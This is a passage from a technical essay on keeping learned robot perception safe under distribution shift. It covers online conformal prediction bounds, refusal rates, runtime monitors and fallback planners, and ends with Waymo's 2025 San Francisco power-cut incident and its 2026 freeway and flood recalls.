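Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the prediction set missed the right answer in round $t$ and 0 if it contained it, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, which makes the next set slightly smaller.

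If the level falls below zero, the set contains every possible answer and can't miss. If it rises above one, the set is empty and has to miss. The level therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up all its changes over $T$ rounds gives

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\right|\ \le\ \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With a starting level of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the right-hand side is 0.905/50, or about 1.8 percentage points, so the average error is between 8.2% and 11.8%. After 1,000 rounds, the margin is about 18 points.

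The same argument gives a tighter upper limit on misses, which is the limit that matters for safety. The level can fall by at most 0.105 from its starting point, so the number of misses can exceed 10% of the rounds by at most 0.105/0.005, or 21. A run of 10,000 rounds can therefore have at most 1,021 misses. This holds for every sequence of inputs, even if pedestrians change their behavior in response to the robot or the company replaces the model halfway through.

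Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility and on county results from the 2020 US presidential election. They sorted the counties by time zone to imitate the order in which results arrive. The ordinary method's coverage dropped at each change of time zone, while the adaptive method's stayed near its 90% target. They measured coverage over windows of 300 counties or 500 trading days. A 500-day window with 90% coverage contains 50 misses, and the average doesn't show whether they were close together.

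The robot could have this problem. Suppose it passes 800 easy scenes without a miss, which raises the working level from 0.1 to 0.5. With the ten calibration errors from earlier, the margin around the estimated distance shrinks from 2.0 m to 0.6 m. If it then starts to snow, the method can miss 112 times in a row before the level falls below zero. The error rate over the 912 rounds is only 12.3%, but at one estimate a second, the misses last almost two minutes and could all happen at one crossing.

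With a step size ten times larger, 12 misses would lower the level from 0.5 to below zero. But it would take only 80 easy scenes to raise it to 0.5, and set sizes would vary more from round to round.

Gibbs and Candès also bound the error rate at a single moment, but only with assumptions about the inputs. Let $\alpha_t^*$ be the level that would give exactly 10% error at time $t$. Their result, in the ideal case where the scores' distribution is known, limits the average squared gap between the current error rate and the target to

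$$\frac{1+\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big|\alpha^*_{t+1}-\alpha^*_t\big|+\frac{\gamma}{2}.$$

Without any shift, a step size of 0.005 allows a typical gap of 5 points. If the ideal level moves by 0.0001 per round on average, the same step size allows a typical gap of 15 points. The size of the shift therefore determines what the developers can claim about any one moment. The follow-up paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), gives a method that adapts to the size of the shift without needing it in advance, but the method's short-term bounds still depend on that size.

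Requiring the long-run guarantee to hold for every sequence can also make a method disagree more with an oracle, an ideal rule used for comparison. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) considers methods whose average error must approach the target at a rate of $T^{-\beta}$, whatever the data. The smallest worst-case disagreement with the oracle grows like $\sqrt T$ for $\beta$ up to one half and like $T^{\beta}$ above that. With a fixed step size, Gibbs and Candès' method has $\beta=1$, so it may have to keep disagreeing with the oracle at a constant rate, however long it runs.

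### Getting the right answers

The adaptive method needs feedback after every round on whether its set contained the right answer. A robot that drives on can measure how far the path was clear, but one that turns back because it expects an obstacle may never get that measurement. For the question "Has the light turned green?", someone has to look at the recording to determine the right answer.

Runs of errors can last longer when the right answers arrive late. With a delay of 500 rounds, the level doesn't begin to fall until 500 rounds after the first miss, so the run of 112 misses could grow to about 612. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) studies guarantees for this case.

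Other methods need the right answer less often. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), the system learns the right answer only when its prediction set contains that answer. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) assumes that each right answer arrives with a fixed probability. An operator can ensure this, regardless of the weather, by having a person label a random 5% of scenes, though collecting 10,000 answers would then take about 200,000 rounds.

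Xie suggests suspending a calibration guarantee when a monitor detects a new regime, and rebuilding it under the new conditions. In the meantime, the robot needs another way to operate safely.

### How often the system will abstain

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that a system can meet a long-run coverage target without being useful. For example, it could return every possible distance in 90% of rounds and an empty set in the other 10%, which gives exactly 90% coverage but no information about the distance.

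The adaptive method can end up close to this without anyone intending it. Suppose that in heavy snow the robot's set misses the right answer whenever it leaves anything out. With a 1% error target, the method still brings the long-run error rate to 1%, but only by returning every possible answer in 99% of rounds. A planner can't use such a set, so in practice the robot abstains 99% of the time. In an easy summer, the robot might almost never abstain under the same guarantee.

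For Rejectron, the known limit on refusals contains the distance that the error guarantee avoided. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that

$$\text{refusals under } Q\ \le\ \text{refusals under } P+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

where TV is total variation distance. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) calls a low refusal rate under $Q$ "impossible in general", since $P$ and $Q$ may be very different. If the robot refuses 1% of calibration scenes, the limit for the winter mixture with 15% snow is 16%. For the camera with warmer colors, whose images a simple program can recognize 84% of the time, the limit is at least 69%. The actual rate could be much lower. If no scene is more than ten times as likely in deployment as in calibration, it is at most 10%, but then the developers have to defend the factor of ten.

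Refusals also rise in experiments. In the letter tests, SelectiveNet refused 21% of ordinary lowercase letters and 46% of a mixture that was half capitals. Emde and colleagues trained their medical system's guide on PubMedQA, then tested the system on MMLU questions about subjects such as anatomy and nutrition. With a limit of $10^{-10}$ on the sampled off-topic responses, it scored 14.1% on these questions and 47.7% on PubMedQA. The same model scored 65% on the MMLU questions under a much looser rule, so refusals explain most of the loss. The strict limit made the system nearly useless for these questions, although the limit held just as well for them as for PubMedQA.

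The delivery company needs staff to handle refusals. Suppose it has 200 robots that each judge ten difficult scenes an hour, and a remote operator needs one minute for each refusal. At a refusal rate of 1%, there are 20 refusals an hour, which keep one operator busy for a third of the time. At 16%, there are 320, which is more than five operators can handle. If the company has only two, robots will wait at curbs, and some may wait in more dangerous places.

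The company can, however, count refusals without knowing any right answers. A random sample of 1,000 winter scenes would let it estimate a refusal rate of 16% to within about two percentage points, as of the day it collects the sample. Before the first winter it has no such sample, so the number of operators it hires depends on what it assumes about December's inputs.

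## Robot trials of input limits, monitors and fallbacks

A shortage of operators need not make the robots dangerous if each robot can wait somewhere safe for an answer. Similarly, a component that fails on snow need not cause an accident if another part of the robot detects the failure and stops the robot at the curb. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue that designers should judge how the whole robot copes with unfamiliar inputs, because the accuracy of one learned part is a poor guide to that. For example, a delivery drone can safely fail to recognize a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed, but it will crash if it misses a nearby tree.

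The same paper says it is "often unclear how large distributional uncertainty sets should be". A runtime monitor partly avoids this question. Suppose the component fails on a share $q$ of scenes, the monitor misses a share $m$ of those failures, and the fallback always works. The robot then fails on a share $qm$ of scenes. At the winter failure rate of 16%, the robot fails on 0.8% of scenes if the monitor misses 5% of failures, and on 6.4% if it misses 40%.

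The developers no longer need a radius for this calculation, but they need to know $m$ in December. To show with 95% confidence that $m$ is below 5%, they would need 59 random December scenes on which the component fails, and the monitor would have to catch all of them.

An average miss rate can also be misleading because inputs within one trip resemble each other. Sinha and colleagues point out that engineers train on shuffled images from many kinds of weather, but a vehicle usually meets only one kind per trip. If a monitor with a 5% miss rate made its misses independently, its chance of missing five scenes in a row would be about 3 in 10 million. If all five misses have the same cause, such as snow on the lens, the chance could be close to 5%.

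### Asking a person

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a planner called KnowNo that turns conformal prediction into a rule for when a robot should ask for help. It works as follows:

1. A language model receives a text description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next actions. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
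2. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct, and the software records the probability of each letter.
3. Every option whose probability reaches a calibrated cutoff goes into the prediction set.
4. If the set contains exactly one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose from the set. If the right action isn't there, the person halts the robot.

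Ren and colleagues set the cutoff using 400 scenarios that people labeled with the right action. Labeling took 1.5 hours for one-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones. Because the robot reuses the same calibration set, they want the guarantee to hold for at least 99% of the sets they could have drawn. With 400 scenarios and a target of 85%, they need to set the cutoff for about 89% coverage.

In a task with several steps, the steps are not exchangeable, because each action changes what the robot meets next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole task as one case and score it by the lowest probability the model gave to the right action at any step. If that score reaches the cutoff, the prediction set contains the right action at every step. The robot then either takes the right action or gets it from a person, so it stays on a correct path throughout.

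The table gives the results of two tests on real robots. In one, a robot sorted toy food according to a person's tastes. In the other, a robot did kitchen errands such as putting a bowl in a microwave. Many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

| | Toy food, several steps | Kitchen, one step |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Chose the right actions | 76% | 87% |
| Completed the task | 74% | 76% |
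| Asked for help | 58% of steps, 92% of trials | 67% |
| Completed the task if never allowed to ask | 38% | 51% |

In both tests the robot chose the right actions about as often as promised. In the kitchen it completed tasks less often than that, because the guarantee assumes that the text describes the scene correctly and that the robot can carry out the actions it chooses. The guarantee also assumes that people answer correctly. The toy-food test had only 50 trials, so its 74% completion rate is compatible with a true rate of about 60% to 85%.

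The guarantee does not depend on how good the language model is. When Ren and colleagues replaced the kitchen robot's model with GPT-3.5 and recalibrated, the robot still chose the right action 87% of the time, but it needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. If the delivery company's robots needed help at the original 67% rate, their 2,000 difficult scenes an hour would produce 1,340 questions, enough to occupy 22 operators. Ordinary deliveries should be less ambiguous than these tests.

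The guarantee depends on where the scenarios come from. For the toy-food test, Ren and colleagues drew three items at random from a fixed collection of 28 and placed them on a table with two plates. For the simulated tests, they filled in a template with blocks, bowls, colors and directions, then replaced some words with vaguer ones. The guarantee covers only further random draws from the same collection or template, so its radius is zero and it doesn't extend to new kinds of food or ambiguity. Ren and colleagues suggest that a household robot could collect its calibration data from its owner, which would make the guarantee more relevant to that home but not to others.

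In a new kind of scene, whether the robot asks or acts depends on how the model's probabilities change. Suppose the delivery robot has a cutoff of 25% and reaches an unfamiliar crossing. If the model gives "wait" 55% and "cross" 35%, the set contains both and the robot asks. If an illuminated advertisement leads the model to give "cross" 92%, the set contains only that action and the robot crosses without asking. If no option reaches the cutoff, the set is empty and the robot also asks. The calibration data do not show how often the model would be confident and wrong at an unfamiliar crossing.

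### Keeping a fallback within reach

A robot may be moving when it asks for help or raises an alarm. In a factory, pressing the emergency stop usually ends the danger. Kojima, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* that an emergency stop is not enough for robots that share homes and public places with people.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) plans the fallback before anything goes wrong. It defines a recovery set of states in which the robot can stay safe without its learned perception. Examples are a drone that has landed in a field and a delivery robot standing on a wide sidewalk. The controller takes only actions that leave the robot able to reach the recovery set using its simpler sensors.

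The main test simulates an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network trained on clear mornings estimates the aircraft's position from camera images. When rain began after 20 seconds, the estimates became so inaccurate that, without a fallback, all 20 simulated aircraft ran off the runway.

The alarm in this system has its own guarantee. Sinha and colleagues use conformal prediction to set its threshold so that it detects, at a chosen rate, perception errors too large for the controller to tolerate. They treat each whole run as one case, so they need not assume that successive images are independent. The guarantee holds even if the score behind the alarm is poor, because calibration then produces more false alarms rather than more misses.

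But this calibration requires runs in the new conditions, including some with perception failures. It needs far fewer examples than retraining the network, and it suits a company that knows conditions will differ and can run a few trials first. The delivery company could use it for snow after some test drives in snow, but not for conditions nobody had thought to try.

### How a delay enters the controller's constraints

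*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, the next system from the same laboratory. A fast check compares each scene's embedding with those of earlier, uneventful scenes. If none are similar, the check raises an alarm, and a slower language model assesses whether the scene is dangerous and which fallback to use.

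Suppose the delivery robot is $d$ meters from the curb when the alarm sounds, drives at a constant speed $v$ until the answer arrives $\tau$ seconds later, and can brake at $a$ meters per second squared. It can still stop before the road if

$$v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}\ \le\ d .$$

With 3 m to go and $a=1$, a delay of 1.5 seconds allows a speed of 1.4 m/s, a brisk walk. A delay of 3.1 seconds allows 0.85 m/s, and 18.9 seconds allows 0.16 m/s. The last two delays are the average times that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, queried over the network, took to reason through a scene in the AESOP tests.

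AESOP applies this reasoning to any robot whose motion engineers can model. It uses model predictive control, which plans several seconds ahead, carries out only the first action, and plans again. Let $K$ be the longest possible delay and $T$ the length of the plan, both in time steps. At each time $t$ the controller plans one normal path and one recovery path for each fallback $i$ under consideration, with these constraints:

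- **Physical limits:** every path obeys the robot's dynamics and its limits on position, speed and control.
- **A common first action:** all the recovery paths begin with the same action as the normal path, $u^i_t=u^0_t$, so carrying it out leaves every one of them open.
- **A common stretch during the delay:** the recovery paths share their actions from $t$ to $t+K$, so $u^i_{t+k}=u^j_{t+k}$ for $k=0,\dots,K$.
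- **A safe end:** recovery path $i$ ends in recovery region $i$ at time $t+T+1$.

After an alarm, the robot leaves the normal path and follows the common stretch, which usually means slowing down. The controller keeps replanning and subtracts the time already spent waiting from both $K$ and $T$. When the language model's answer arrives, the robot either takes the chosen branch or returns to its normal path.

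Sinha and colleagues prove that a robot that starts with a valid plan always has at least one fallback within reach, and that it reaches the chosen recovery region within $T+1$ steps of the alarm. The proof is by induction. Dropping the first action from the current recovery path and adding a final one that keeps the robot inside the region gives a valid path for the next step. Such a final action exists because the designers choose only regions in which the robot can remain.

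Dropping an action also shortens the common stretch by one step. Before an alarm, the next plan must again have a common stretch of $K$ steps, and two recovery paths may not be able to share that many. A single path always meets this requirement, so the theorem guarantees only one fallback during normal driving. After the alarm, $K$ shrinks by one at every step, so every fallback available when the alarm was raised remains available until the answer comes.

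Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 drone flights, each with a dangerous event at a random time and a 1.5-second delay before the language model's answer arrived. With AESOP, the drone reached the recovery region chosen by the language model every time. A version that kept recovery paths but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and a controller that planned a recovery only after the answer arrived succeeded in 15%.

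The theorem predicts the 100% for any images, since the proof doesn't involve them. The figure measures whether the drone reached the chosen region, not whether the choice was right. The theorem assumes that the alarm sounds, the answer arrives within $K$ steps, and the recovery region is actually safe that day. An answer over a mobile network can easily come late. GPT-4's delays had a standard deviation of almost 4 seconds, and Sinha and colleagues leave the choice of a fallback after a timeout to future work.

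### How often AESOP's alarm fails

AESOP sets the threshold of its fast check so that about 5% of ordinary scenes trigger the check. This controls false alarms on familiar scenes but doesn't limit misses, for the same reason that the detection theorems didn't, so the miss rate can only be measured by testing.

Sinha and colleagues tested the check in a driving simulator with two kinds of anomaly based on real incidents: a stop sign pictured on a billboard and a truck carrying unlit traffic lights. One version of the check used Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to embed a list of the objects in view. Another applied CLIP directly to the camera image. In a second test, the researchers took the routes where anomalies appeared out of the record of ordinary scenes, so those routes were new to the monitor.

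| | Text embeddings (Mistral) | Image embeddings (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed anomalies, familiar routes | 5% | 14% |
| False alarms, familiar routes | 5% | 5% |
| Missed anomalies, new routes | 4% | 1% |
| False alarms, new routes | 19% | 57% |

On new routes the monitor did not miss more than before, but false alarms rose from 5% to 19% with text and to 57% with images. False alarms are safer than misses, but they could make a delivery robot in a new neighborhood slow down at more than half of its scenes and wait for a language model. The operator could reduce false alarms by adding ordinary scenes from the new neighborhood to the record, and would only need to know that nothing went wrong in them, without labeling them further.

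The low miss rates are less reassuring than they look because both tests used the same two kinds of anomaly. The text version also received corrected object lists, because the object detector had trouble with simulated images. With the detector's own lists, the best text version was right about 70% of the time. A list of objects can also leave out what makes a scene dangerous. "Traffic signal, bus, illuminated advertisement" describes thousands of harmless crossings as well as the one in Tallinn, so its embedding would probably be close to several on record.

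After the alarm, the slower model can also make mistakes. On written descriptions of scenes an air taxi might meet, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning failed to call for a fallback in 11% of dangerous anomalies and called for one in 10% of harmless ones. If the fast check missed 5% of dangerous anomalies and the slower model missed 11% of the rest, about 15% would get no fallback, even if the controller never failed. The delivery robot's winter failure rate would then be about 2.4%. Today's models would probably do better than GPT-4 on the same descriptions, but the developers would still have to test them on December's scenes.

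Hodge and colleagues describe the same difficulty in safety engineering. In a complex environment, a system needs something like an out-of-distribution detector to recognize that it has left its operational design domain. The safety argument then depends most on the detector in scenes outside the domain, where the developers have the least data about how well it works.

### Listing the dangers in advance

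A recovery region can be unsafe if the designer's information about it is incomplete or out of date. For example, a drone's designer may mark a roof as a landing site, but the roof may be crowded with people when the drone needs to land. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* with FORTRESS, a system that finds fallback locations in the current camera image and plans a route that avoids whatever looks dangerous.

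Before any alarm, a vision-language model marks possible destinations, such as empty flat roofs, and a language model lists broad kinds of danger for the setting, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". These slower steps took between 4 and 16 seconds on average, depending on the model. After an alarm, the robot needed 0.01 seconds to check a description for danger and 1.3 seconds to plan a route.

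This check also compares embeddings, but with those of the listed dangers. For each danger, the software measures its similarity to descriptions of known safe scenes and sets a threshold that only a small share of them cross. A new description that crosses any threshold counts as dangerous. The method needs no examples of accidents. When the researchers walked ANYmal, a four-legged robot, around a room under construction, "person" and "ladder" each passed the check, but "person on a ladder" was flagged as "Worker Injury".

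Ganai and colleagues offer this as an answer to open-ended inputs. They argue that dangerous scenes vary almost without limit in their details, but that most fall into a limited number of categories that a language model can name in advance. This is more plausible than claiming that anyone could list the scenes themselves. In tests on written drone scenes, detection generally improved as the list grew toward 50 categories, and the additional categories did not greatly increase false alarms.

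However, the miss rates in one setting did not hold in another. The table shows the share of dangerous scenes missed with about ten headings, for three embedding models.

| Embedding model | Boat scenes (written) | Road scenes (written) | ANYmal robot (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage AI | 3% | 19% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 17% | 49% |
| Qwen2 | 22% | 35% | 18% |

Voyage AI's model missed 3% of the dangers to boats but 41% of those around the walking robot. For the delivery robot in winter, a monitor that missed 3% of dangers would reduce failures to 0.5%, while one that missed 41% would leave them at 6.6%. The models also ranked differently in the two settings, so even choosing the best one required data from the robot itself. Calibration would not have warned a developer who chose the model for its results on boats, because the thresholds come from safe scenes alone.

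When asked directly about each scene, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini missed none of the dangers around the ANYmal robot but labeled 30% of the safe scenes dangerous. It also took 2.7 seconds per answer, too long to check every point along an escape route.

The theorem in this paper guarantees that the robot will reach its destination without entering any region marked as dangerous. It assumes that the robot strays from its planned path by no more than a known distance, and that the planner widens each region by more than that distance and takes small enough steps. The theorem does not cover dangers that the embedding check missed, because they have no marked region. FORTRESS also relies on a separate monitor to raise the first alarm, so it can fail when either that monitor or its own check misses a danger.

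In a simulated city, Ganai and colleagues found that FORTRESS produced safe landing plans more than 90% of the time. A planner modeled on AESOP, which had no way to judge a landing site, sometimes headed for roofs with fire trucks or crowds. The comparison shows how much AESOP's theorem depended on someone choosing the recovery regions well. FORTRESS still treats a dangerous region as a stationary circle of fixed size, which suits fixed hazards such as a burning roof better than moving ones such as a cyclist.

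### Contracts on the component's outputs

Some checks ignore the images and consider only the component's outputs. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes such a method for an aircraft that taxis using a camera. Engineers can model the controller and the aircraft's motion, but not the camera, the perception network or the weather. The method uses the models of the controller and motion to work out which perception outputs would keep the aircraft on the taxiway.

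The same method works for a delivery robot that has to stay on a sidewalk. Suppose the robot can be at the left edge, in the center or at the right edge, and the component estimates which. The controller moves the robot one position right if the estimate is "left", one position left if it is "right", and straight ahead if it is "center".

| True position | Estimate "left" | Estimate "center" | Estimate "right" |
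|---|---|---|---|
| Left edge | moves to center | stays at left edge | leaves the sidewalk |
| Center | moves to right edge | stays in center | moves to left edge |
| Right edge | leaves the sidewalk | stays at right edge | moves to center |

Six of the nine combinations contain a wrong estimate, but only two are dangerous. The contract therefore forbids only "right" at the left edge and "left" at the right edge. Păsăreanu and colleagues compute such contracts automatically by tracing each violation back to the last output that could have prevented it. They prove that each contract is the weakest possible, meaning that the whole system is safe exactly when the perception half satisfies it.

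This proof involves no input distribution, so it has no radius. But it assumes that each command moves the robot as the model predicts, which may be false on ice. Engineers can at least measure wheel slip and include it in the model, as they can with rangefinder error.

Nobody can prove that the perception half obeys the contract, because a proof would require a model of every image the camera might produce. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest enforcing the contract during use, with a monitor that blocks forbidden outputs. But to check the contract in the table, the monitor would need the robot's true position, which the perception component is supposed to determine.

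A monitor can sometimes work without measuring the robot's position. If the robot starts in the center and every command works as modeled, the monitor can calculate the position from the earlier outputs. It would allow a mistaken "left" in the center, which moves the robot to the right edge, and block a second one. If the starting position is unknown, any "left" might come at the right edge and any "right" at the left edge. The monitor then has to block both outputs, even when they are correct, so the robot can only drive straight ahead. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove more generally that a contract based on less information never allows more sequences of outputs, and often allows fewer.

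Earlier outputs don't help with the question "Has the light turned green?" The full contract forbids answering "green" while the light is red, but a monitor that receives only the answers can't distinguish a correct "green" from a wrong one. Because the method forbids any output that might lead to a violation, it blocks every "green". The robot is provably safe, but it never crosses the road and so can't make deliveries on the other side.

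The developers could loosen the check to get the robot moving. For example, it could require five "green" answers in a row and at least 20 seconds since the last one. This would guard against a component that flickers between answers, but not one that mistakes an illuminated sign for the signal, because that mistake would last as long as the sign stayed lit. All five wrong answers would pass, and the proof would no longer apply.

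Developers of language-model products face the same choice. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, observe that guardrails tend to offer either broad coverage with weak enforcement or strong enforcement of limited scope. A second model can judge the meaning of a reply, but such validators often make mistakes. The paper's framework for conversational systems lets one model check another's replies during the conversation. The researchers used it in autism therapy at home and in schools, and they do not claim an absolute formal guarantee for it.

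Even where a contract protects the robot, the company has to know how often the monitor will interrupt it. Păsăreanu and colleagues estimate this from the network's error frequencies in tests. Those frequencies depend on the images, so in snow the robot could be just as safe but stop every few meters.

A second source of information can remove some of the conflict between safety and usefulness. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention that other sensors sometimes supply the true state. If a crossing broadcast the state of its signal by radio, the monitor could allow "green" only when the broadcast matched. The safety argument would then depend on the radio link, and an engineer can bound that link's errors without knowing anything about advertisements, snow or the angle of the sun.

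## Operating records and safety rules

California lets Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, carry paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) summarizes the state's rules. The manufacturer names the operational design domain for its cars, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has to be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury. The rules don't require a robustness radius.

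On November 21, 2025, the California DMV approved a larger operating domain for Waymo, adding more of Northern and Southern California. A month later, Waymo's cars had problems in San Francisco, which had been in the domain for years.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo built its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the Commission that a car may also ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and that the car then waits until the agent answers.

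The agents don't watch the cars continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they respond when a car sends a request, and the car can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Waymo's filing doesn't give the number on duty during the outage.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account, including the views of the police, fire and emergency departments. The table combines the two accounts.

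| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals. Its cars cross them without notable trouble for several hours. |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power. |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual number, and answers slow down. |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car. It arrives 40 minutes late. |
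| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service. |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of incident reports. |

The cars mostly recognized the dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the 829 cars that operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals, which is consistent with that share. It also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, apparently mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

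Some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so nobody outside Waymo can tell how many came from waiting for an agent. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymo cars blocked transit vehicles.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account supports that reading. Waiting briefly at a dark junction is a sensible precaution for one car, but a row of waiting cars blocks the street. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if remote assistance handles each car separately.

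### Requests that share a cause

Waymo wrote that its confirmation rule dated from early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. The delivery company's operators can illustrate how a rule works in smaller outages and then fails in a large one.

Two operators can together answer 120 questions an hour, and the company's 200 robots normally send only about 20. If the questions arise independently, the chance of more than 120 in an hour is negligible. If a small blackout affects 40 robots and each starts sending 1.5 questions an hour, the whole fleet sends 76 an hour, and the operators can still keep up.

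If the blackout affects all 200 robots, they begin by asking 300 questions an hour. A waiting robot asks nothing new, so the queue levels off once the robots still moving ask exactly as many questions as the operators can answer. With $N$ robots, $c$ answers an hour and $r$ questions an hour from each moving robot, the number waiting is

$$W=N-\frac{c}{r}\qquad\text{if } rN>c .$$

Here $r=1.5$, so 80 robots keep moving and 120 wait an average of one hour each. Two more operators would cut the number waiting to 40 and the average wait to ten minutes.

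These numbers are made up, but Waymo describes the same sequence: a "concentrated spike" in requests produced a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. Waymo doesn't explain why the spike came at about 5 p.m., hours after the first signals failed. The sun had just set, which may have made the junctions harder to judge. The company has little reason to exaggerate its own backlog, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that its representative Sam Cooper said at a city hearing that "we did not perform well". So it seems that a fallback that copes with rare, independent requests can fail when one event makes many inputs unusual at once.

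It is less clear how many agents would have been enough. Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or the waiting times. At the March 2026 hearing, its representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators the company had relative to its fleet.

The outage also strained the people who would normally help when the agents could not. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one staff member stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city's 911 operators received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department's calls rose by 58% over 24 hours. Firefighters who reached the burning substation that caused the outage had to first move a Waymo car blocking the way. One event can overload agents, hotline staff and firefighters together, so a designer who counts them as three independent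 safeguards would overestimate their combined reliability.

Waymo has made two changes that address the backlog directly. Its staff now get an alert when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner than in December, when almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension. Staff can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests.

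The second change addresses the common cause, but agents will catch fewer mistakes because cars that send fewer requests rely more on their own judgment. Waymo considers that judgment reliable at dark signals, and the 7,000 crossings are some evidence for this. Neither change would obviously help if smoke or a crowd made the cars hesitate. An alert based on all requests from a district, whatever their subject, could catch a surge whose cause nobody had listed.

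Large events were still a problem in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) describes gridlock involving Waymo cars during the Fourth of July celebrations. The mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. That gridlock may have had a different mechanism. Other companies could have the same weakness, since robotaxi operators around the world rely on remote human help to varying degrees, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

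### Construction zones and flooded roads

During the power cut, the cars mostly detected that something was wrong, but in several freeway incidents in 2026, some apparently did not. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety agency, lists six events in April in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to the report, the software may have failed to recognize the zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards.

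Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled the software on 3,871 cars, began installing a new version on June 16 and returned to freeways from June 25. In November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. The DMV barred Waymo from California freeways starting November 11, citing "recurring incursions" despite the earlier corrections, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo said the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collision. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo announced two more recalls later that month, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control. Rivers (2026) puts the number of cars at 4,488 in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

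Construction is an obvious category of road hazard, but the cars had trouble with details such as a gap between cones or a second hazard nearby. Waymo had the category by April at the latest, and two rounds of corrections did not cover the variants that came next. This casts doubt on the idea, used in the FORTRESS system for robots, that a short list of categories can cover an endless variety of dangerous scenes.

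The 13 events in the recall report fall on only three dates. The cars run similar software, and several can meet the same closure on the same night, so the 13 events carry much less information than 13 independent failures would. We also can't calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many construction zones the cars passed correctly.

A flood in April exposed a different weakness, an inadequate response to a hazard the car had detected. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that detected possibly impassable water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo temporarily used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding, and it later recalled 3,791 cars. Restricting the inputs this way works as long as the company can predict where the water will be.

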